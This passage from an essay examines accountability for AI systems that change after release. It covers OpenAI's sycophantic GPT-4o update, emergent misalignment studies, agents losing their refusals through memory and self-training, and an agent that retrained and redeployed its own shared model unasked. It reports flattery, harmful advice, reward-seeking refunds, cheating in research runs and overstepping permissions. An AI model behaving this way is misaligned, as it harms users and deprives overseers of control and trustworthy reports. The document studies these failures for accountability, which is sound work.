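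There is evidence that OpenAI could have foreseen this kind of harm. In 2021, a researcher had identified sycophancy as a risk of training on human approval. In March 2025, Altman and other leaders had received puzzling emails from people who believed that ChatGPT understood them as nobody ever had, and Altman asked colleagues to investigate. Gretchen Krueger, who had worked on policy research at OpenAI, told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that some of the harm from training chatbots to keep people coming back "was not only foreseeable, it was foreseen". OpenAI wrote in its report that the use of ChatGPT for deeply personal advice had grown a great deal within a year and had not been a primary focus. This might excuse the company for underestimating how many people would be at risk, but it hardly excuses having no test for a behaviour that its own rules discouraged.

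The decision about what to restore is harder to excuse than the failure to follow up a warning with HH, because the staff knew about GG's fault and accepted some of it in exchange for other benefits. OpenAI described the replacement as an earlier version with "more balanced responses". It was GG, the update of late March, and Altman had written that "the last couple of" updates, which included GG, were too sycophantic. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, OpenAI did not want to lose GG's gains in maths, science and coding by going back further. It adjusted the restored model's system prompt, though OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) later acknowledged that such instructions affect a model's output less than further training does.

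Hill and Valentino-DeVries found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine of them were hospitalized and three died. These cases extend well beyond the few days when HH was in use, so they cannot be attributed to the withdrawn update. A crisis during a conversation also does not prove that the chatbot caused it. The cases do make the choice of GG more consequential than the choice of HH, because people used GG for longer.

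### What users could have known

OpenAI wrote that it had not proactively announced the update because it expected the change to be fairly subtle. However, Altman posted on 25 April that the company had "improved both intelligence and personality", and in an entry of the same date in its *Model Release Notes*, OpenAI described "subtle changes to the way it responds" that would make the model more proactive and better at guiding conversations. Users who read these notices would have known that the model had changed, but not about the flattery.

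A longer announcement would not have helped much, since a provider cannot disclose an effect it has not recognised. The most OpenAI could have told users was that some of its testers had doubts, which would still have been useful to someone deciding whether to trust the chatbot's enthusiastic response to a plan.

Users of the ChatGPT website also could not keep the old version. Accounts differ on whether the update reached developers. Neowin's *OpenAI releases improved GPT-4o model with better intelligence and personality* (2025) reported that it was available only in ChatGPT, while The Decoder wrote that one developer endpoint always led to the latest ChatGPT model.

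Within two days, users identified the problem that OpenAI's review had missed. They compared absurd answers in public, often after trying to trick the chatbot into giving them. Someone who asked in private whether to give up their medication had nothing to compare the answer with and may have welcomed it. They also had no warning and no practical way to examine the model, so even the lenient reading of the tracing condition gives no reason to shift responsibility for the chatbot's behaviour from OpenAI to them.

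### What OpenAI promised and what it has done since

In its report, OpenAI promised to block launches over behaviour problems, such as deception or a bad personality, even when the evidence is a tester's impression and the A/B results are good. It said it would add tests for sycophancy to the launch process, give more weight to hands-on testing and in some cases let volunteers try a model early. It also said it would announce even subtle updates and explain their known limitations. In a shorter explanation published a few days earlier, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI had promised to give long-term satisfaction more weight in training and to offer users a choice of personalities.

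The clearest progress has been in testing. For GPT-5, released in August 2025, OpenAI scored answers for sycophancy and used the scores as a reward signal in training. On a fixed set of conversations, the new default model scored 0.052, against 0.145 for the latest GPT-4o, where lower is better. In early tests with real users, sycophantic answers were 69 per cent less common among free users and 75 per cent less common among paying users. Because OpenAI trained the model on similar scores, part of the gain may come from the model learning to score well rather than becoming less sycophantic. But outside researchers also found improvement. *ChatGPT’s yes-man era may finally be coming to an end*, a Digital Trends summary of a Wall Street Journal report of October 2026, cites a study by researchers from City University of New York and King's College London that found GPT-5.2 substantially safer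 than GPT-4o. It also cites work by the nonprofit laboratory Transluce, which found GPT-5.6 Sol less likely to reinforce possible delusions.

OpenAI has also added tests for mental health and emotional reliance to its routine review before launch. Its *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* compares the default model of 15 August 2025 with the version of 3 October, so readers can tell which versions the results describe. The next model, GPT-5.1 Instant, did slightly worse on the mental health test than the October version, though better than the August one, and OpenAI released it. That may have been reasonable given the small difference, and the staff who made the decision had a measurement of the problem, which nobody had for HH.

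The promise about communication has fared worse:

- In June 2025 OpenAI published known limitations with an update to ChatGPT's voice feature. Its notes on changes to the style of its default models in February, March and May 2026 describe how the answers should improve but give no known limitations of the new style, though the May note does mention the removal of canvas, a feature for writing and coding.
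- On 10 January 2026 it shortened the time that GPT-5.2 Thinking spends on a question at two settings, and by mistake at a third, where users had asked for longer reasoning. It made another cut on 3 February. The release notes first mention any of this on 4 February, when OpenAI reversed the mistake.

For 25 days, people who had chosen the longer setting got less reasoning than they had asked for. OpenAI had not intended this, so for at least part of that time its staff may not have known either.

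Outsiders cannot easily judge whether problems with a model's behaviour now block its launch. In June 2025 OpenAI withdrew a version of o4-mini, a smaller model, less than a week after deploying it, because automated monitoring had detected more flagged content. Faster detection after release is useful, but it is different from refusing to launch a model. In March 2026 OpenAI updated GPT-5.3 Instant to reduce teasing phrases such as "You'll never believe…", which encourage people to keep talking, so at least one such habit had reached users again. OpenAI also still faces commercial pressure. In October 2025 Turley told all employees that the company faced its greatest competitive pressure yet, and an accompanying memo set a goal of increasing daily users by 5 per cent by the end of the year.

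A launch that OpenAI had stopped would not appear in its release notes, so only its internal records could settle the question. Some of those records may become public. Tech Times' *ChatGPT Faces 42-State Probe* (2026) reports that on 12 June 2026 a coalition of 42 state attorneys general served OpenAI with a subpoena for its records on sycophancy, among other things. By October at least 13 lawsuits over alleged harm from GPT-4o had also been filed, and a court may ask in those cases who at OpenAI had read the testers' warnings.

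## Fine-tuning that changes more than it was meant to

OpenAI's staff knew what they had changed in the April 2025 update and had the whole model to test. A customer that fine-tunes a supplied model usually knows far less. It provides examples of the work it wants done, such as support emails or program code, and expects the model to improve at that work and otherwise stay the same. OpenAI wrote in April 2024 that thousands of organisations had trained hundreds of thousands of models through its fine-tuning service, which had opened in August 2023.

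In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, Qi and colleagues (2023) found that fine-tuning a model even on harmless, widely used data could weaken its safety behaviour, though less than fine-tuning on malicious data did. They concluded that a model that is safe at release may not stay safe after a customer fine-tunes it.

### The insecure code experiments

In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 programming exchanges in which a user asks for help with code and the answer contains an undisclosed security flaw. Afterwards the model wrote insecure code more than 80 per cent of the time, as expected. But it also gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to programming, an effect the researchers had first reported in February 2025. It wrote that AI should enslave humans,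 and when a user complained about her husband, it suggested having him killed.

Betley and colleagues use the term "emergent misalignment" for cases where training on a narrow task leads a model to behave harmfully in unrelated matters. They asked models eight open-ended questions many times, excluded incoherent answers, and had another model score the rest for harm. The fine-tuned GPT-4o gave misaligned answers 20 per cent of the time, and the original GPT-4o never did. Among other fine-tuned models, the rate was about 50 per cent for the newer GPT-4.1 and lower for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o mini.

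They also trained three kinds of comparison model:

- one on secure code, in otherwise very similar training
- one on examples that taught it to comply with harmful requests
- one on the same insecure code, but with users who explicitly asked for the flaws, for example for teaching

None of these models became misaligned in the same way. The last comparison is the most informative because the code was identical and only the request differed. Betley and colleagues therefore suggest that the effect depends on the intention the examples imply, which is malicious when a programmer secretly adds security flaws but not when a programmer writes them for a class.

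Other researchers have looked for the cause inside the model. Some found features linked to a "toxic persona", which the training strengthens and which then affect answers on any subject. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) is part of this work. Others attribute the effect to the training process. According to *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026), nobody can yet decide between these accounts, because each rests on different models, data and training methods. A customer therefore has no settled theory for predicting from its own examples what else they will change.

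### How far the effect holds

The 20 per cent figure overstates how often the fine-tuned GPT-4o gave harmful answers in general. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, point out that Betley and colleagues chose the eight questions because the answers were interesting. On the 48 questions that Betley and colleagues had fixed in advance, the rate was 6 per cent.

Schreiber and Goldstein then repeated the experiment on GPT-4o and 12 open-weight models, training each open-weight model twice. GPT-4o again became misaligned. Only two of the open-weight models, each with more than 200 billion weights, did so both times. But training on reckless medical advice produced significant misalignment in all 12 models they tried. Some of this is unsurprising, since many of their test questions were about harm and safety, which is close to what the medical examples taught.

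Domingues and colleagues used a broader test. They fine-tuned eight open-weight models on each of 13 datasets and compared each fine-tuned model with its original on 3,202 test items covering eight kinds of behaviour, including deception, discrimination and sycophancy. Each score is the rise in bad answers divided by the largest rise possible. If a model gave deceptive answers 60 per cent of the time before fine-tuning and 77 per cent afterwards, its score for deception is 17 divided by 40, or 0.425.

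Averaged over all datasets and behaviours, scores ranged from 0.565 for Ministral-3-14B to 0.001 for Qwen3.8-27B. Domingues and colleagues found no clear relationship with model size. This is compatible with Schreiber and Goldstein's finding that the link with size came mainly from models above 200 billion weights, because the largest model Domingues and colleagues tested had 70 billion.

The two newest models in the comparison changed least, but this may not mean that developers are solving the problem. Qwen3.8-27B has an unusual design, and the fine-tuning method could adjust only part of it, so the training may have had less effect overall. The other, Gemma-4-31B, averaged only 0.079 but scored 0.425 for deception. Domingues and colleagues trained each model only once on each dataset, and none of these studies fine-tuned a closed commercial model newer than GPT-4.1.

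The original experiment was artificial in another respect, since every one of its 6,000 examples was flawed. A real company might train a model on its own code without knowing that a small part of it is insecure. Betley and colleagues cite a study in which at least 75 per cent of the examples had to be insecure before the effect appeared, which would make an accident unlikely. But Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional misalignment*, found that a smaller share can have an effect that the usual questions do not reveal. They mixed insecure code with ordinary helpful conversations, then asked the eight questions in their usual form and again with an instruction to format the answer like a piece of code:

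| Model | Insecure share of the training data | Misaligned answers, usual form | Misaligned answers, code format |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 20% | under 0.4% | 22.3% |
| GPT-4o | 90% | under 0.4% | 25.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 20% | under 2.1% | 31.2% |
| GPT-4.1 | 90% | under 2.1% | 43.3% |

Models still gave some misaligned answers in the code format even when only 5 per cent of their training examples were insecure. Dubiński and colleagues also qualify one of the original comparisons. GPT-4.1 models trained on insecure code written for teaching answered ordinary questions normally, but a significant share of their answers were misaligned when the question mentioned an educational purpose.

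### Why the provider's tests no longer apply

A provider's safety tests are evidence about the weights it tested, and fine-tuning changes those weights. If a provider had reported that GPT-4o gave no misaligned answers to the eight questions, that would have been true of the model it supplied but not of the one Betley and colleagues fine-tuned from it.

Updates by the provider also make old test results unreliable, but the provider has the new version and can test it. A fine-tuned version belongs to a customer who has far fewer tests, and those tests probably concern the task it was tuned for. By that measure the insecure code model was a success, since it had learned to write the kind of code in its training examples.

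Repeating the most familiar kind of safety test, in which a tester asks a model for something plainly harmful and checks that it refuses, might not help either. Betley and colleagues found that their models fine-tuned on insecure code typically still refused such requests while giving harmful answers to innocent questions. Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *An Emergent Mirage*, likewise saw no strong sign of the problem on a standard test of this type. A customer could therefore confirm that the model still refuses to help build a weapon and wrongly conclude that the rest of the provider's safety report still holds.

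When developers try to repair a model by training it further on good examples, the results can also mislead. Rao and colleagues trained one open-weight model on risky financial advice and then on safe advice. About 40 safe examples seemed to remove the resulting misalignment, and a second round of risky advice did not bring it back. They then noticed that the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones. Once they made the lengths similar, the second round of risky advice did make the model misaligned again. This study covered a single model, but Dubiński and colleagues found a related problem in GPT-4o and GPT-4.1. After training on insecure code and then on up to 10,000 examples of helpful conversation, these models could pass the usual questions and still give misaligned answers when the prompt resembled code.

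### What a customer could test

Few customers could repeat all of a provider's pre-release tests, but a customer can ask the fine-tuned model and the original model the same questions. Comparing the answers shows what the training changed, and the customer doesn't have to judge how safe the original was.

The test questions should mostly lie outside the fine-tuning task. The customer should also score different kinds of behaviour separately, because a single overall rate shows roughly how much a model has changed but is a poor guide to which behaviours have changed. Domingues and colleagues found that models trained on insecure code scored zero on average on the eight usual questions, although discrimination had risen by 0.18.

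Some questions should also resemble the training data in subject, wording or format. In another experiment, Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4o on recipes. The fish recipes, a fifth of the total, were poisonous. The model gave no misaligned answers when a user was bored on a road trip, but 8.7 per cent of its answers were misaligned when the user was bored on a fishing trip. Someone who didn't know what was in the data would be unlikely to ask about fishing, but the customer might.

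Asking enough questions need not be expensive. If 1 per cent of a model's answers are misaligned, 100 answers will include none 37 per cent of the time (0.99^100 ≈ 0.37). With 300 answers, the chance of missing the problem falls to about 5 per cent. At the prices Chauvin and his co-authors gave for GPT-4.1, one run of 100 algebra questions costs about 4 cents. Open-ended questions need longer answers and a second model to score them, but a few hundred should still cost dollars rather than thousands of dollars. The full set Domingues and colleagues used, with up to ten answers per question, would cost perhaps a hundred times as much, which is still reasonable for a hospital or a bank.

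Staff time is probably the larger cost. Schreiber and Goldstein had two models score the same 100 answers, and the models agreed only moderately. Somebody should therefore read the answers that a scoring model flags and a sample of the rest.

A customer may also be able to avoid the problem during training. Schreiber and Goldstein saved copies of each model as training progressed. In five of the seven cases where insecure code caused misalignment, an earlier copy had learned at least 90 per cent of the task and was not yet misaligned. Betley and colleagues had doubted that stopping early would work, because in the model they studied the coding skill kept improving after misalignment began. The disagreement is partly about how much of the skill a customer will give up. Stopping early did not work for the medical advice, where the models became misaligned long before they had learned 90 per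 cent of the task. Stopping early also requires saved copies, which Schreiber and Goldstein say OpenAI's service does not provide. They instead trained GPT-4o with much smaller adjustments at each step, which removed about three quarters of the misalignment and kept nearly all of the skill.

### Whether anyone understands the result

The provider knows how it trained the base model and how that model behaved in tests, but may know nothing about the customer's data. The customer knows its data and what it wants the model for, but knows the base model only through the provider's documents and its own use. Knowing only what their own side knows is not enough for an engineer at either one to meet the tracing condition.

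Sharing what they knew would not have been enough for the provider and the customer to foresee how the insecure code model would behave. The provider would have found flawed code in the 6,000 examples and nothing about enslaving humans, and the customer would have read about a well-behaved model in the test reports on GPT-4o. Betley and colleagues had both the data and access to the model, and the result still surprised them and others in the field. For the same reason, they warn that a provider may not be able to identify dangerous fine-tuning by screening the data that customers submit.

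A customer may miss a problem in its own data. *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data* reports an experiment in which a misaligned model generated sequences of numbers and the researchers removed numbers with bad associations, such as 666. Training another model on the remaining numbers could still make it misaligned. A company that trains a model on another model's output could therefore read every line of that output and see nothing wrong.

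Better knowledge of the base model may eventually help predict the unintended effects of fine-tuning. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, found that measurements inside a model before fine-tuning could partly predict which questions it would answer badly afterwards. These measurements require access to the weights, so only the provider can take them for a closed model, but a customer with the expertise could take them for an open-weight model.

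For now, the most reliable way to learn what a fine-tuned model does is to test it. As with Matthias's learning lifts, a person can do this without knowing how the behaviour arose, so the tracing condition is easier to meet than the split in knowledge suggests. An engineer at the customer could meet it if she has compared the original and fine-tuned models on suitable questions and accepts responsibility for the result. She could not explain why the model had changed, and a cue she had not thought of might still trigger bad behaviour, but no one has complete knowledge of an unmodified model either.

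Shared understanding can contribute to this, as inspectors and mechanics contribute to a pilot's understanding. The provider could supply its test questions and the base model's results for comparison. If the training ran on the provider's computers, the provider could also run those tests on the fine-tuned model and send the customer the results. The customer would add questions based on its own data. The condition would not be satisfied if each party knew its half and nobody looked at the whole. That would repeat the case of the programmers and commanders described by Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, with the provider assuming that the customer has tested the new model and the customer relying on tests of the old one.

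If neither the provider nor the customer tests the fine-tuned model, the customer seems more responsible, since it chose the data and decided to use the result. European law has its own test for when such a customer takes over the provider's duties. Morally, much depends on what the customer could have foreseen. In 2024, a company that trained a model on careless code could have expected bad code and perhaps weaker refusals, but hardly advice to commit murder. Since 2025, it could have known that harm may appear in unrelated subjects, which is specific enough to guide its testing. A small business may not follow this research, but a provider that sells fine-tuning should. The provider would share the blame if it offered the service without a warning or any practical means of checking the result.

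A customer also cannot test once and rely on the result for good. When a provider retires the base model, the customer has to train a new one, and the same data can have very different effects on different models, as the scores from 0.001 to 0.565 suggest. According to OpenAI's *Deprecations*, the company closed self-service fine-tuning to new customers in May 2026, and existing customers cannot start new training after 6 January 2027. It also scheduled its Evals platform, on which customers could build and run tests, to shut down on 30 November 2026. Some of these customers will probably turn to open-weight models, which they can examine and keep as long as they like. Developers will not see how customers train these models, so the testing will be entirely up to the customers.

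## Agents that change through memory or by retraining their own model

A customer that fine-tunes a model decides to change it and chooses the examples, but an AI agent can change without anyone making such a decision. Many agents save information from one task and use it in the next, and some experimental agents also retrain the model they run on. Ren, Chen and colleagues (2026) write in *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* that self-improving agents are moving from research prototypes into deployed systems, and that the main goal is for them to adapt from experience with little or no human input.

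### How an agent remembers

A language model retains nothing from one request to the next. What it writes depends on its weights and on its context, the text that reaches it with the request. To give an agent a memory, developers add software that saves text outside the model and puts some of it back into the context later:

1. After a task, the software saves a record of what the agent did and how it turned out, a summary of what worked, or a fact about the user.
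2. When a new task arrives, the software searches these entries for the ones most relevant to it.
3. It adds them to the context alongside the standing instructions and the new request, and the model produces its answer from all of this text together.

The model's weights stay the same, but its answers depend on the text it is given. For example, a customer might ask a shop's service agent about a late parcel. In the agent's first week, the context holds only the shop's instructions and the question, and the agent looks up the delivery. Six months later, the context may also hold three earlier conversations in which a refund earned a five-star rating, and the agent offers a refund that the customer didn't ask for.

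Examining the model would not reveal this change. Its files would have the same hash as before, and the hourly test that Chauvin and his co-authors developed would detect nothing, because it sends the model a single letter without the agent's memories. The provider's safety tests would still be accurate for the model, but they would apply to the agent only as it was on its first day. Memory also makes copies diverge, as Hatherley and Sparrow describe for hospitals, because each customer's agent collects its own memories.

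### What happens to safety as agents change

In *Your Agent May Misevolve*, Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) tested whether agents become less safe as they improve themselves. They distinguish four parts that an agent can change: its model, its memory, its tools (small programs that it runs to do a job) and its workflow (the sequence of steps it follows). After each task, an update rule, θ′ = f(θ, τ, r), changes one or more of these parts. Here θ is the agent's current model, memory, tools and workflow, τ is the record of the task, r is the feedback and θ′ is the changed agent. A person writes f, usually to make the agent perform better, but nobody chooses θ′, because it depends on the tasks and feedback that the agent happens to receive.

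| What changed | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Memory | Requests for harmful code, before and after a coding agent stored strategies from earlier work | Refusals fell from 99.4% to 54.4% |
| Workflow | Requests for harmful code, before and after automatic optimisation | Refusals fell from 36.3% to 5.6% |
| Model | Standard safety tests, before and after the model trained itself | Every model became less safe |
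| Tools the agent wrote | 25 pairs of tasks in which the agent could reuse its own tool | Unsafe in 65.5% of cases, averaged over eight models |
| Tools from the internet | 371 samples of popular software with hidden malicious code | The most careful of six models refused 7.3% |

In the memory test, the agent ran on Qwen3-Coder, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba. It spent three rounds solving ordinary programming problems and summarised what had worked as strategies, which were then included with every later request. Afterwards it successfully carried out 20.6 per cent of the requests for harmful code, up from 0.6 per cent. Shao and colleagues suspect that agents rely too heavily on past experience. When they added an instruction to treat the memories as reference material and decide independently, the agent refused 66.9 per cent of the requests, more than without the instruction but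 still far fewer than before it had memories. Part of the drop in refusals may come from the added text itself rather than its content, because the comparison was with an agent that had no memory.

In another experiment, the researchers wrote the memories themselves. In each of 40 cases, they gave an agent a history of past actions and their ratings, followed by a new request. Without the history, none of the seven models did anything unsafe. With it, leading models such as GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro repeated actions that had earned good ratings, against the interests of users or the business, in more than 60 per cent of cases. One medical agent, whose history showed success with reassuring patients, told a patient with a gunshot wound to breathe deeply. The researchers wrote these histories to test for this fault, so the figure does not indicate how often it would happen in real use.

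They also simulated 100 rounds of conversation between a service agent and its customers, and gave the agent ten test requests every ten rounds. Its answers stayed about as safe until round 60, when they became much less safe. The logs showed that between rounds 50 and 60 the agent had given a refund to a customer with an unreasonable request and received a high rating. It then treated refunds as a way to earn high ratings. A supervisor who tested the agent after round 50 would have found nothing wrong. If she had later read the new entry in its memory, she would have seen an accurate record of one conversation, and could hardly have predicted from it how the agent would treat the next ten customers.

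When the model itself changes, safety seems to decline gradually. Shao and colleagues studied a method called Absolute Zero, in which a model sets itself coding problems and learns by solving them. They tested the model's safety after every ten steps of a 200-step training run, and the share of safe answers drifted downwards. Another agent, which operates a computer and trains on its own failures, refused harmful instructions and avoided phishing websites before this training but did neither afterwards.

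Safety declined even when the training data that models made for themselves contained nothing openly harmful, so a person who read all of it would have had no warning. Qi and colleagues had already found that harmless data can weaken a model's safety, but in their study people chose the data. Additional safety training repaired only a little of the damage. For one model, it raised the share of safe answers from 59.5 to 62.75 per cent.

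The workflow result has a simpler explanation. The agent began with a single step, in which a model wrote an answer. After 20 rounds of optimisation for programming ability, the best workflow had the model write three answers and then selected one. This is a common technique, and an engineer who reviewed the workflow would probably have approved it. But the selection step favoured detailed answers, which put refusals at a disadvantage because they contain little detail.

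If that step always preferred an answer to a refusal, the agent would refuse only when all three attempts were refusals. At a refusal rate of 36.3 per cent per attempt, three independent attempts would all be refusals 4.8 per cent of the time (0.363³ ≈ 0.048), which is close to the measured 5.6 per cent. Attempts at the same request are not independent, so the match may be partly luck, but the calculation illustrates how an ordinary improvement could remove most of an agent's refusals.

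The tool experiments measured how often agents handle tools unsafely, but did not compare the agents with an earlier state. In one pair of tasks, the agent first unpacks an ordinary archive and may write a tool to do so. It later has to unpack an archive that could overwrite files elsewhere on the computer. About half of the failures came from a flaw in the tool, and the rest from careless use of a sound one. For tools from the internet, telling the agent to judge whether a project was safe before adopting it raised the most careful model's refusal rate from 7.3 to 69.0 per cent. A deployer could add that instruction in a minute, so leaving it out would be hard to excuse.

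Pu, Gao and colleagues (2026) survey more recent work in *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models*. One 2026 study they cite found that accumulated experience can weaken an agent's safety. In other work they cite, stored skills made agents worse at their tasks, or the scores used to decide whether to accept a change rose while the answers became less correct.

Faults can also pass from one version of an agent to the next. The Decoder's *Meta's hyperagents improve at tasks and improve at improving* describes agents developed by researchers at Meta and several universities. Each agent is a single program, with one part that performs tasks and another that rewrites the whole program, including itself. Pu and colleagues report that Roesner and Kohno (2026) gave such an agent practice tasks involving self-signed security certificates, which no independent authority has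 vouched for. The agent added a permanent instruction to skip the certificate check, which confirms that a program has connected to the right website. Later versions inherited the instruction and wrote insecure code for harmless tasks, even after further improvement on clean practice tasks. An engineer who knew only the latest practice tasks and scores would have had no reason to suspect this, but could have found the instruction by reading the program.

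### A model that writes its own training notes

Instructions and memory entries are text that a person can read and delete. When an agent learns by changing its weights, there is no such text to inspect. Zweiger, Pari and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Adapting Language Models*, developed a method at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology that lets a language model produce its own training material and learn from it. In their main experiment, the model had to absorb a passage well enough to answer questions about it later without seeing it:

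1. The model reads the passage and writes notes, usually a list of things that follow from it. From a passage about a bridge that opened in 1932, it might note that the bridge is older than the Second World War.
2. A short round of fine-tuning on the notes produces a slightly changed copy of the model.
3. The copy answers questions about the passage from its weights alone.
4. The researchers compare the results of several sets of notes and train the original model to write more notes like the most useful ones.

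They used a model with 7 billion weights and measured the share of questions it answered correctly:

| Training material | One passage at a time | 200 passages together |
|---|---|---|
| None | 32.7% | 32.7% |
| The passage | 33.5% | 32.2% |
| The passage and the model's own notes, before it learned to write better ones | 39.7% | 41.0% |
| The passage and notes by GPT-4.1 | 46.3% | 39.4% |
| The passage and the model's own notes, after it learned to write better ones | 47.0% | 43.8% |

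Training on the passage alone hardly helped. The model's notes eventually worked slightly better than those of GPT-4.1, a much larger model, but the smaller model still got more than half of the questions wrong.

The second experiment used visual puzzles and a model with 1 billion weights. The model chose how to vary the example puzzles and which training settings to use. It proposed five ways of training itself on each of eight test puzzles, and 29 of these 40 proposals (72.5 per cent) led to the right answer, compared with 8 before the model had practised making them. Zweiger and colleagues had selected puzzles that they knew the model could solve with the right training. A 2026 opinion column in Mint, an Indian newspaper, reports that the model solved over 70 per cent of the puzzles, but that figure is the share of successful proposals.

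When the researchers trained the model on one passage after another, its accuracy on the earlier ones gradually declined, which is the catastrophic forgetting that Hatherley and Sparrow warned of. Testing a single set of notes took 30 to 45 seconds, because each test requires training and questioning a new copy of the model. The method also needs prewritten questions about every passage, and whoever writes them decides what counts as an improvement. Here the questions covered only the passage, so notes that taught the model its content but also weakened the model's refusals would have earned the full reward.

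*STABLE* (2025) adds a check that measures the effect of each proposed edit before the system applies it, and rejects the edit or reduces its size if it would make the model forget too much. A person cannot follow every edit, but she can choose what the check measures and know what the system will retain.

No major company appears to sell a general-purpose language model that updates its weights from use. The column in Mint, written by a lawyer, says that AI companies fix a model's weights before release and have not yet shipped models that keep learning, and attributes this to safety concerns. According to Digital Trends' *Anthropic just showed an early version of self-improving AI*, Anthropic's Dreaming feature lets Claude agents review previous work and learn from their mistakes between sessions. Since Anthropic promises customers that the weights of a dated model version do not change,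 the feature presumably relies on stored notes. Narrower products, such as the lifts Matthias described, have learned from use for decades.

The columnist expects this to change and imagines a law firm whose model updates its weights with every opinion the firm writes and every correction a partner makes to a draft. Every partner would then be training the model, but none would see what it had learned from the others.

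Researchers have also let models edit their own weights directly, without training. The Rio Times' *Preprint Says AI Model Rewrote Own Weights* (2026) covers a November 2026 preprint by Jiajun Fan, Ge Liu and nine co-authors. They gave an open-weight model access to its 27 billion weights, along with graded answers to practice maths problems. The model could test an edit up to 20 times before submitting or withdrawing it. In eight sessions it submitted three edits, the best of which raised its accuracy on new problems from 57.2 to 63.8 per cent. Three smaller versions either made no edit or made edits that broke them. Every session started from the original weights, so the gains did not accumulate, and The Rio Times found no independent replication.

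The same article describes an experiment in which OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra changed 0.016 per cent of a small model's weights and raised its score on a maths test from 7.9 to 48.1 per cent. The share of weights changed is therefore a poor guide to how much a model's behaviour has changed.

### A coding agent that replaced its own model

In all of these experiments, researchers had set out to let the system change. The AI security lab Irregular tested whether an agent would retrain its model without being asked. Irregular's *Agentic Self-Modification in Open-Weights Systems*, published in September 2026, describes a system that ran two copies of one open-weight model, both loaded from the same stored weights. One copy powered an application that translated plain requests into kelp, a query language that the researchers had invented. The other powered a coding agent that maintained the application.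 Collins (2026) reports in *Irregular AI lab spots agents switching models without humans instruction* that the model was one of Alibaba's Qwen models.

The application initially scored zero on the kelp tests. The researchers told the agent that users were getting wrong answers and asked it to make the system handle their queries correctly. They did not mention training. The agent had access to the application's code, the model's weights, and tools for testing, training and deployment. It identified the model as the source of the problem, fine-tuned it and deployed the result. From then on, the application and every new copy of the coding agent ran on the retrained model.

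Fine-tuning was a reasonable engineering fix, because the model did not know kelp and fine-tuning is a standard way to teach a model something new. Agents were more likely to propose it when they had access to the weights and training tools, and less likely when the application's own code offered a clear way to fix the problem. More capable models proposed fine-tuning even when nothing in the task or the code suggested it, but they were less reliable at completing the whole update, from training to installation, than at proposing it. The researchers built a setting in which the agent could do all this, so the experiment does not show how often it would happen in a company.

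Irregular also showed that such an update could remove a learned refusal and make the model reveal sensitive information. The change affected every service that used the shared model.

### Who answers for a change that nobody approved

Suppose this happens in a company. The engineer who reported the wrong answers checks some kelp queries, finds them correct and closes the task. She may not know that the model has changed unless she reads the agent's log. Her colleagues who run other services on the same model know even less, since they never asked for a repair. Alibaba, which published the original weights, has no way of finding out. On the stricter reading of the tracing condition, the new model is outside human control because nobody understands it. On the lenient reading, the engineer might still be in a position to understand it, but only if the log is clear and she has a reason to open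 it.

Responsibility can still trace back to an earlier decision, because somebody gave the agent the weights, the training tools and the power to install a new model. The lift company in Matthias's example knew it was selling lifts that would keep learning, whereas nobody in this company decided that the model should change. But as Irregular points out, the instruction specified a result and left the means open. A person who gives an agent such an instruction can foresee that it may use any means within its reach, including replacing a model on which other services depend. That risk is specific enough to guide precautions, and there has been a published example of it since September 2026.

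It may be harder to find who made this decision. One team might have given the agent training tools so that it could run experiments, and another might have let it install software updates. Each permission is sensible, but Irregular observes that the two together can produce lasting changes that no one separately authorised. Neither team would have considered the combination, so the fault would lie with whoever was responsible for reviewing the agent's permissions as a whole, or with the managers if they had assigned that review to nobody. Van den Hoven's view that designers must enable operators to be responsible applies here too, because the engineer cannot supervise a power that she does not know the agent has.

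A change made by a machine need not cause this difficulty, because people can still decide on the change and examine its results. Digital Trends describes an experiment in which Anthropic asked Claude Sonnet 5 to improve the behaviour of an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a more powerful model. Over about 60 hours, Sonnet tried more than 50 ideas and developed a training method that used about 2,400 examples. Sonnet did most of the work, but people chose the problems, supplied the models and computers, and judged the results. They also monitored 1,601 automated research runs and found cheating in 39 of them.

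Irregular recommends separate controls on whether an agent may modify a model and on how people evaluate and approve the result. Fan, Liu and their co-authors likewise want a person to approve every model that another model has made. This person would learn little from the kelp scores alone, so she needs to compare the old and new models on questions outside the repair, as a customer does after fine-tuning. She should not leave this comparison to the coding agent, because that agent now runs on the model being examined.

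Pu and colleagues add that reviewers must be able to identify what changed and why the change was accepted, and to undo it. They warn that a system that can alter its own auditing or rollback procedures could make later oversight ineffective. The company should therefore keep the logs, the tests and a copy of the old weights where the agent cannot change them.

Approving each change is less practical for memory. An agent that handles dozens of messages an hour could store hundreds of entries a day, and the refund example suggests that reading them would not reveal much. *Self-Evolving Agents with Anytime-Valid Certificates* (2026) proposes a design that freezes the underlying model and issues an auditable certificate for each change the agent makes to itself. The certificates would help an investigator, but somebody still has to examine them before a harm occurs.

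Repeated testing seems more promising. A shop could put the same 50 customer requests to its service agent every evening, with the agent's current memory in place, and restore the previous day's memory if the answers had changed. Restoring a memory is easy if the shop keeps copies. The manager, who knows which refunds are unreasonable, could judge the answers without technical knowledge, and would then understand the agent well enough to take responsibility for it.

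Home users will not run such tests, and the provider cannot read everyone's notes, but it can test the assistant before release with the kind of memory it would have after a year of use. In the experiment with 40 invented histories, every model behaved safely as long as its memory was empty.

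## Medical device changes approved in advance in the United States

Before an AI medical device goes on sale in the United States, its manufacturer can choose which later changes it will accept and how it will check for them, and ask the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to approve those choices. If the FDA agrees, the manufacturer can later release those changes without a new application.

### Why ordinary approval does not suit software that learns

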